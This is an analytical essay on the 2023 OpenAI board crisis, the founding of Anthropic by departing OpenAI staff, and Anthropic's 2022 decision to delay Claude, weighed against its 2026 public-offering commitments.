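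### The staff letter

The letter had 505 signatures, out of 700 employees, in an early count on Monday, November 20, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 650 by 11:45 that morning. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770 (97 percent) by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

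The signatories threatened to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for Taylor and former congressman Will Hurd as independent directors. They accused the board of saying that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Sutskever confirmed the substance of that accusation. At a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even more direct. Her answer makes sense under the Charter, which allows OpenAI to fulfill its mission by helping somebody else succeed. The employees cited it as proof that the board was unfit. They may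 simply have doubted, as Sutskever did at the time, that closing OpenAI would help anyone. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

#### Why people signed

Loyalty to Altman is consistent with the demand for his return and the celebration afterwards, but signing the letter did not necessarily mean that a person thought he was honest. Two of the best-informed signatories, Sutskever and Murati, distrusted him. Sutskever had written the memo about Altman, and Murati had supplied most of its evidence.

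Murati and Sutskever both said they were afraid for the company. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that she had wanted Altman to stay and asked the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to prevent the company's destruction. Another signatory, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote at the time that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". This fear was partly self-fulfilling, because the company was in danger from so many people possibly leaving, and each new signature made that more likely.

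Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had paid yet. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. According to the same article, the writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter, but the article does not name the firm or give a source. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

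The share sale would explain why employees wanted Altman back at OpenAI rather than a job with him elsewhere. But it cannot be everyone's reason. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his equity, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. A better test would be to compare signatories by the value of their shares, but nobody has published such a comparison. If recent hires with little to sell signed as readily as people who stood to become rich, the sale would explain less of the support for Altman.

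The evidence that colleagues pressured people to sign is only circumstantial. The number of signatures rose by more than 200 in a day, and it would have been uncomfortable to be among the last few dozen who had not signed. Read writes that on Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, begged Sutskever, who signed the letter, to change his mind. But people also sign quickly when they agree with a letter and think it is urgent.

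#### What the letter can show about culture

The signatories only threatened to leave, which is weaker evidence of what they believed than leaving would have been. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes how Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them. They would probably have lost the share sale by leaving, but they would not have been out of work. The board gave way within about a day, so nobody knows how many would have left.

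We therefore cannot infer from the letter how many employees trusted Altman or cared about the mission. Employees also signed without having seen the memo, so we don't know how they would have weighed the evidence against him. The letter is good evidence, however, that the board's formal authority had little legitimacy among the staff. Employees had agreed in writing to put the Charter first, but when the directors responsible for upholding it used their authority without explaining why, 97 percent of employees demanded that they resign.

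This surprised Sutskever, who had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way". He had co-founded OpenAI and worked there for eight years, so his mistake suggests how hard it is to predict from an organization's espoused values what its members will do in a crisis. In Schein's terms, the staff also learned directly from the crisis that the board could not make its firing of the chief executive last.

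### What people say the episode teaches

Many commentators concluded that nonprofit control was the danger. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, emphasized that the board did not need the consent of investors such as Microsoft to fire Altman. Nadella promised changes to OpenAI's governance that Monday and said "surprises are bad", according to Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*.

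The record does not support this lesson very well. WilmerHale criticized the speed of the firing and the lack of notice or an inquiry, all of which a nonprofit board can correct without giving up control. Boards of ordinary companies also fire chief executives. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, reported that people were comparing the firing to the removal of Steve Jobs from Apple, a business with shareholders. Before anyone knew that Altman would return, the comparison also supplied a familiar plot in which a board foolishly drives out a founder who later comes back.

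OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, an unusual arrangement meant to let the board put the mission before returns. If the board ignored a share sale valuing the company at $86 billion, as critics complained, the arrangement was working as intended. A better criticism is that the board had less power than it appeared to have. It could dismiss Altman, but it could not stop Microsoft from hiring him or the staff from following him.

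The employees' slogan implies another lesson, that a united staff is the safeguard. Staff unity may well have protected OpenAI from collapse in November 2023. It would be much less useful against a chief executive who misled the board, because most employees would have no way of knowing. Murati and Sutskever knew more than most and still signed the employees' letter. Staff unity could protect a leader whether or not the board had good reason to act.

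### The board that followed

GeekWire describes a text thread from November 21, shown at the trial, in which Altman, who was not yet back in his job, asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors for the new board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

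That evening Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too "mercurial". Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he wanted to save the company, and asked whether they could live with it. Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of Microsoft's influence over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions.

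Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep it from blowing up. This is the clearest case of someone using a version of the story to justify a choice. Experienced executives were the remedy if the trouble was an amateurish board, but a chief executive who resisted oversight would have called for directors willing to investigate him. Nadella gave this explanation more than two years later, but it fits the thread, where most of the people named were business executives.

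Microsoft also obtained a nonvoting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress" over the previous eight months, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the thread. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive welcomed the appointments as a sign that "adults are now running the company" rather than people with "esoteric agendas". OpenAI also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a board committee on its mission and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline seems a sensible response, since Sutskever had been passing around screenshots in secret.

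By May 2026 the board had eight members, including Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one left who had voted to fire him. The nonprofit kept formal control after the 2025 restructuring, but Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new directors were pressing harder for returns to investors and that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination". This is an opinion, and no comparable dispute has tested it.

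### What has faded

The old board's version was forgotten partly because its statement included no examples, so people supplied their own theories. Columbia Journalism Review describes how Reuters, citing anonymous sources, linked the firing to a troubling research development called Q*. By the time Toner's testimony and Sutskever's memo gave more detail, most people had been discussing other explanations for years.

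OpenAI's explanation for the firing also changed. On November 17, 2023, its board said that Altman had not been candid, which is a claim about his conduct. In March 2024, OpenAI attributed the firing to "a breakdown in trust", which could be anyone's fault. The directors' claim that a lack of candor kept them from doing their job has almost disappeared from the later explanation. The change resembles the preemptive neutralization that Anteby and Molnár found at Snecma.

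The trial revived the original accusation, though often as a joke. During the crisis Altman had texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and her reply, "Sam this is very bad", became a popular meme. Books have also changed details of the story. An excerpt from a 2025 book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says the directors came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade the staff. Hagey also wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer, which Sutskever denied under oath.

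*Artificial*, a film directed by Luca Guadagnino, may soon reach more people than any of these accounts. It centers on the 2023 crisis, according to mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own* (2026). It premiered at the 2026 New York Film Festival and is due in cinemas on Christmas Day. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins* (2026) describes its Altman, played by Andrew Garfield, as a manipulative Bond villain. In *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, Albergotti (2026) judged from the trailer that this portrayal was less interesting than what had happened.

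Amazon's film studio originally planned to release *Artificial*. *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal* (Strange, 2026) links the change of distributor to Amazon's deal with OpenAI, though the timing alone does not establish the reason. If the film succeeds, most people may remember a version of events in which Altman was the danger. That version is closer to what the former directors believed than to anything OpenAI has published since they left.

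## The departure from OpenAI that founded Anthropic

Nearly three years before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, a group of his senior colleagues decided they could no longer work for him. They left in late 2020 and started Anthropic. In the standard version of the story, they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, so they built a company that would. Huamani (2026) gave much the same account in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, writing after Anthropic's first day on the stock market that the seven founders wanted a company that "more clearly prioritized safety".

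Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left because it thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei, who led the group, did not get along with Altman. Other accounts emphasize OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, or arguments about who was in charge and who got the credit.

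### The exit

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research. His sister Daniela also worked there, in recruiting and engineering management. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for an account of their departure that *The Atlantic* published in September 2026. 龙 summarizes the account in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Jack Clark, the policy director, typed "I love you all" into the chat at the end of a company-wide video meeting in December 2020. OpenAI then removed Clark, Amodei and five others from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops.

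Both sides were prepared. According to another Chinese summary, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), the seven had been using a secret Slack group to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. They called the exit talks "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees could leave, how long they would refrain from hiring each other's staff, who could keep research documents, and whether they could criticize each other in public.

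### Safety and control

Amodei was worried about OpenAI's direction long before he left. In 2017, Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI, and the company needed money. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate, which gave Greg Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. Amodei asked which governments, and Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* describe the episode in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

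In an email that December, Amodei warned his colleagues that the plan would intensify an arms race and could lead to human rights atrocities. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The email is good evidence that Amodei objected on principle at the time, but he stayed for three more years, so the plan cannot fully explain his departure.

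Amodei raised a related objection when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to assist a safer project, and the most likely way to do that was to let the project acquire OpenAI. Amodei therefore wanted to make sure Microsoft could not veto an acquisition. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. This was reportedly one of the occasions when Amodei thought Altman had misled him.

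Other evidence fits the standard version less well, because it shows that Amodei's caution had a lot of influence at OpenAI. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in *The Information*, says that before GPT-3's training began, his safety team feared the model might be AGI. Their concerns delayed Microsoft's investment by months. Amodei also pushed for reviews of whether research was too dangerous to share, and made much of his team's code private while OpenAI still encouraged openness. A lab that ignored safety would not have allowed this. The reported disputes were mostly about who would control future AI, and less about whether a particular model was safe.

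### Trust, power and credit

By 2018, Amodei had doubts about all three of OpenAI's leaders. In 2017, at Musk's request, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had drawn up a list of employees and their contributions. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. When Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not run the company, and Altman promised that they wouldn't. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

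A few months after promoting Amodei in November 2019, Altman accused him and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to complain to the board about Altman. Altman said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called the executive into the room, but the executive had no idea what Altman was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The Amodeis started shouting at him. Later, during the private testing of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers. Amodei said afterward that he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

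Most of these stories seem to come from Amodei's side, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI. But people who stayed at OpenAI made similar complaints. Mira Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, and Sutskever's 2023 memo to the board began by accusing him of lying. Sutskever was one of the people Amodei had wanted to keep out of power, so he had little reason to repeat Amodei's grievances. This makes distrust of Altman the best-supported explanation.

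Quarrels over status are also well supported, though Anthropic's own account mentions them less often. To Vima reports that Amodei was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, because Amodei thought he had contributed more to it. He was also angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. When Altman made Amodei vice president, Altman emailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

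The worst of these fights was over language models. Brockman wanted to work on them, but Amodei and his sister Daniela refused to let him. Daniela, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Amodei told staff at a meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman either, which mortified Radford.

In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that he would need to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. These demands may suggest that he cared most about power, but someone who believed that Altman could not be trusted with AGI would also have wanted a way around him. Amodei probably did not separate the two motives.

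### Microsoft and commerce

The press first explained the split in commercial terms. In *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes, Matuschak quotes a report that the split "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft invested. Roose also writes that Amodei resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI.

In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei denied that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialization. The Decoder reports that he also denied that technical disagreements were the reason. He said he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere.

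The documents partly support Amodei's denial. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo distinguishing "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. His denial is therefore right if it means that he did not object to selling AI. But he thought OpenAI was too commercial, and the denial goes too far if it means that this had nothing to do with his leaving.

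### What the founders have said since

The Amodeis hardly criticized OpenAI at first. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), they said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed with one another. The bet was that AI would keep improving as developers made models larger, and that safety research should therefore concentrate on large models. Dario said they had been making this bet inside a bigger organization and wanted an organization that made all its decisions with the bet in mind.

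He gave a similar answer in July 2023, in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said the group believed in scale and in safety "even more so than most people there", and that its members trusted each other. This may imply that they distrusted someone else, though he did not say so. TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a conversation among the co-founders, gives a moral reason instead: "We just felt like it was our duty."

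By June 2026 Amodei was blunt about the departure, telling Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). His sister still described it more gently, saying "We were running towards something versus running away from something" in a talk described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

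The first public explanation of the departure was tidier than the later ones, whereas at Cadbury the tidy explanation came after the events. The emails and memo suggest that the later explanations are closer to what happened. The founders may have been polite at first because they had agreed not to criticize OpenAI, a subject that came up in the exit talks, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with a much larger lab.

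Bluntness also became more useful as the companies became rivals. To Vima reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies. A story about untrustworthy leaders at OpenAI supports that brand much better than one about a research bet. According to Z Finance, people at Anthropic have joked that Amodei has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online nickname.

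### What the short version leaves out

Anthropic's founders did as much as anyone to start the race, though in the standard version they seem to have escaped one that other people had started. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page paper called "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence is largely a matter of scale, and the idea helped turn OpenAI towards large language models. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that he led the team that built GPT-2, while Clark's policy team was responsible for its staged release. Amodei then led the work on GPT-3. His group also worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it grows, so a lab can estimate what it will get for its money.

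Even some of the group's safety research sped up AI development. The group helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Amodei told Fortune that most chatbots relied on this method by 2023.

The founders are open about this history, and in 2022 they cited GPT-3 and the scaling laws to show that they were qualified. But they tend to treat these achievements as credentials and seldom as part of the problem that Anthropic exists to solve. Counting them as part of the problem changes the lesson of the story. The people who left OpenAI to build more large models at a company with different leadership had built the largest ones themselves, rather than watching in alarm as others did.

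#### FTX and effective altruism

Anthropic's early funding also complicates its founding story. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, led the company's first investment round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

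Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI largely because of their judgment about whom to trust, but they then took money from a man who turned out to be a swindler. This does not implicate Anthropic in his fraud, and many other people misjudged him too. The episode suggests that good intentions and the ability to recognize one dishonest leader do little to protect people from another.

Bankman-Fried was also a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good. The Amodeis had been close to it from the start. Dario was an early fan of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007 or 2008, and both siblings donated to malaria prevention as students. In San Francisco they shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, the founder of a philanthropy that promoted the movement. Daniela later married him. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early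 employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists.

Amodei has since said that he is not an effective altruist but agrees with some of the movement's ideas, according to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* profile. This could well be true, since people can share a movement's ideas without joining it, and he noted in 2022 that there was no effective altruist community when he discovered GiveWell. The label also became a burden after FTX failed, so a company that wanted investors and government customers had reason to avoid it. His statement may describe his own beliefs accurately, but it leaves out where Anthropic found its first staff and money.

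Anthropic and the community that once supplied its staff and its reputation for caution have grown more distant from each other, and some in that community no longer accept the company's account of itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

### Seven founders, or eight

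The number of founders attributed to Anthropic varies with the source and its purpose. Ben Mann helped develop GPT-3, left OpenAI with the group, and has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore. Twelve days later it filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing's references to co-founders did not include him.

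Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found the explanation in a footnote on page 248. According to the footnote, Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" but will not help decide how the founders' special share votes. A spokesperson said that his role had not changed and that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

The record does not support the conclusion that Anthropic removed Mann from its history just before the sale. Daniela Amodei spoke of an original team of seven in March 2022, and in autumn 2024 she told the investment firm Lightspeed about "my brother and our five co-founders". Her brother also counted seven that year, and a company video in December 2024 showed seven. The official count has been fairly stable, although the title of co-founder has been used more loosely. To Vima reports that nearly a dozen people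 besides the Amodeis left OpenAI within weeks, including several who appear on neither list of founders.

The list of co-founders mattered more once it acquired legal force. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Amodeis and "our five other co-founders" jointly control a share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, adds that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares. A filing has to define exactly who gets to vote, so it can't use the title as loosely as people can at an office opening. Anthropic has not explained why it limited the list to these seven.

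The founders' share is also relevant to why they left OpenAI. If they left because nobody could restrain its leader, one would expect them to make themselves easy to restrain at Anthropic, and they did so in part. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects them to run the company as long as enough of them stay. The employees' support may not be hard to get, given that most of OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman when its board fired him in 2023.

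### Careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic uses the story of its founding to justify building the technology that it warns about. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, divides the case into two claims: that powerful AI is coming regardless, so careful labs have to be at the frontier, and that competition on safety will make the others more careful. Spelled out, the argument needs at least five premises:

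1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whether or not careful developers take part.
2. How safe it is depends partly on who builds it.
3. Developers need models near the frontier to do the most useful safety research and to influence everyone else.
4. A careful developer can stay careful while it competes.
5. The good it does outweighs any harm from speeding up the race.

By 2022, the founders had a decent case for the first premise, that AI was coming anyway. Dario Amodei could list models comparable to GPT-3 from DeepMind, Google, China, South Korea and Israel, and joked that "everyone has one nowadays". But his own team at OpenAI had shown the other developers that such models were worth building. Each new lab that enters the field on this premise also makes AI more likely to come soon.

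There is better evidence for the third premise, at least the part about research. Large models can do things that small ones can't, and these abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. Amodei's example was adding two three-digit numbers, which a model with 5 billion parameters always got wrong and one with 100 billion got right 70 or 80 percent of the time. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, researchers need access to large models to study them. But this doesn't show that they need their own company, since they could do the work inside an existing lab, as the founders had done for years.

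The founders were more modest about the fifth premise in 2022 than Anthropic was later. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other labs, and that Anthropic only needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". Anthropic held back its first Claude model that year. But by November 2026, Huamani reports, the evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

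The obvious objection to the departure is that it turned one frontier lab into two. OpenAI lost much of the team that had been slowing it down and now faced a competitor that understood its methods equally well. Its remaining leaders may have become less cautious as a result, though there is no way to test this. The argument for starting a new lab can also be reused indefinitely. OpenAI's founders had made it against Google before Anthropic's founders made it against OpenAI, and any group at Anthropic that lost confidence in the Amodeis could use it to start another lab.

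#### The race to the top

Amodei replies that a careful competitor changes what the others compete over. He calls this a "race to the top", and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the point isn't to be virtuous". The first lab to adopt a good practice gets some benefit, such as better recruits. Its rivals copy the practice because they don't want to look irresponsible. The first lab then loses its advantage and has to think of something new, but everyone is behaving better.

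Amodei's main example is interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for three or four years without any commercial use, and found that it attracted researchers. Amodei encouraged new recruits to tell the labs they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. He also cites OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which resemble the written principles Anthropic had been using to train Claude.

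These examples are real, but they don't show how much of the change was due to Anthropic. OpenAI had its own reasons to write down how its models should behave, and some of Anthropic's founders had already done interpretability research at OpenAI and Google. The account of the mechanism comes from the person who benefits most from it, so it needs some independent support, such as statements from people at other labs that they adopted a practice because of Anthropic.

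A deeper problem is that the mechanism works best for practices that benefit the lab adopting them. Publishing good research may attract recruits, and predictable models may attract customers. But a lab that waits six months before training its next model mostly loses money and staff, so its rivals have no competitive reason to copy it. Yet if the risks are as large as Anthropic says, this kind of restraint would matter most.

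Anthropic seems to recognize the difficulty. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will not adopt the rest of the plan alone. That position is reasonable for a company that fears falling behind, but it means Anthropic is relying on an agreement among competitors for the most burdensome precautions. Those competitors include OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left because they did not trust its chief executive.

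## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 and its later record

In March 2022, Anthropic's founders said the company should not race ahead of other labs. A few months later they had a working chatbot and decided not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now tells this story as evidence that his company will give up money for safety.

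### The summer of 2022

Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, gives a fairly full account, though it appeared four years after the events. In 2022, Anthropic's roughly 50 employees were discussing on Slack whether to release Claude. Some worried that if it succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei shared this worry enough to hold Claude back. FTX went bankrupt in November, and ChatGPT came out 19 days later. Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023, after Notion, Quora, DuckDuckGo and a few other partners had tested it for months.

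Accounts of the decision rest almost entirely on recollection. Elon Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's founding emails public, but Anthropic hasn't been forced to publish its Slack messages, so outsiders don't know who argued for a release or how strongly. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an early account that Anthropic published in March 2023, states that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic was now deploying Claude, it explains, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This supports the main point of the later story, since the gap matters mostly to a lab worried about spurring on its rivals. But the essay doesn't describe the delay as a commercial sacrifice.

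Anthropic's fear of starting a race may have been sincere, but the company probably had other reasons to wait as well. The fear can't explain why Anthropic took at least three more months to launch Claude after OpenAI had started a race. It may have needed the time to test the model, build a product or find enough computing power, and a company of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users. It had also just closed a large funding round, so it did not urgently need revenue.

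In the summer of 2022, nobody knew how much a chatbot could be worth. Anthropic's staff could guess that holding Claude back would lose them publicity and some customers, but they learned how large the opportunity was only when ChatGPT succeeded. The decision therefore shows that they accepted an uncertain loss, which is less impressive than knowingly giving up a product as successful as ChatGPT.

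If the fear was justified, the delay postponed the race by half a year at most. Some people who follow the labs speculate that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude and hurried because of it, in which case the delay may have achieved even less.

### How a quiet decision became proof

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 without announcing that it had a model too risky to release. According to Fortune (2026), the first model it publicly described that way was Claude Mythos, which it restricted in April 2026. The lack of an announcement makes the 2022 decision somewhat more credible, because Anthropic got very little for withholding a model that hardly anyone knew existed. OpenAI, by contrast, got headlines and job applicants for withholding GPT-2.

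Anthropic got credit for the decision later, as Amodei retold the story. About two years after ChatGPT's release, a *Time* reporter asked him about that summer, and he said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." He was more definite by 2026, when he told the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had been "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and that there would not be enough time to build such systems safely, as NDTV reported. He called the decision a "one-time overhang", apparently meaning that Anthropic briefly had a more powerful model than the public had seen and chose not to use the advantage. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* also quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

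The story thus came to include what Anthropic lost by waiting. Amodei may well be right about that loss, but nobody can check, because it depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude first. Claude might have become what ChatGPT became. It might also have attracted little attention, or drawn more users than a small company could serve. Anthropic still became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

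### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. On the website for the offering, it put a letter from the founders ahead of the financial results. In the passage displayed there, the founders write that AI could speed up science, increase economic growth and help cure major diseases if people manage it well. In an article about how the company let ChatGPT launch first, Singh reports that the founders have also told investors there is one decision they are "prepared to make all over again".

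Being prepared to delay a model is a weaker commitment than promising to delay it. A promise would have to specify what danger triggers a delay, who decides whether that danger exists, and what happens if a competitor goes ahead.

The prospectus, the legal document that describes the company to buyers of its shares, is more cautious. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic makes decisions about developing and releasing models case by case. Its assessments may lead it to delay a release, limit access, or withhold a model from general use. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also notes that the company is a public benefit corporation, so the law permits a costly delay but doesn't require one.

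Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress and hurt its revenue. Such warnings protect a company from shareholders who might later sue over undisclosed risks. They show that Anthropic wanted to keep the option of an expensive delay, but they are weak evidence that it intends to use it. Mowshowitz read the whole filing and thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

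Amodei made a much stronger promise on November 19, just before he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise goes further than Anthropic's decision in 2022, when it delayed releasing a model it had already trained, but Anthropic itself decides when it is confident enough.

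### Whether one sacrifice predicts another

A past sacrifice is good evidence about the future if the same people would face a similar choice. The people are mostly the same, since the founders still run Anthropic and have arranged to keep doing so, but the choice is very different.

In 2022 Anthropic had no customers waiting for Claude. By the third quarter of 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and its revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz estimated that revenue had grown by 45 percent in three months. If that growth continued, and holding back a model for one month delayed all of it by a month, Anthropic would take in roughly $3 billion less in the next quarter. The loss could be smaller, because Anthropic would still win new customers with its older models, or larger if existing customers left for a rival.

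Anthropic could afford such a delay. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which brought in another $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private placement. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of this during a delay.

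Employees also have more to lose. NPR reports that the 5,300 of them hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though the shares are surely distributed unevenly. Non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, told NPR that so much new wealth would probably raise "egos and sense of stakes".

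The founders can overrule Anthropic's trust if the employees side with them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that this could happen in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Employees might equally side with the trust. In 2022, employees argued for waiting, but most of today's staff joined later, and their vote would now affect the value of their own shares.

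Outside shareholders would have difficulty enforcing the trust agreement. According to Sharma, the agreement requires them to hold at least 10 percent of a large class of voting shares for a year before they can go to court. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, few investors could hold that much.

Sharma proposes that before boards approve a launch, they ask the finance department to calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. They would also decide in advance who can order a delay and who can overrule that order. Investors would learn more about a future delay from this information than from the 2022 story.

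### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

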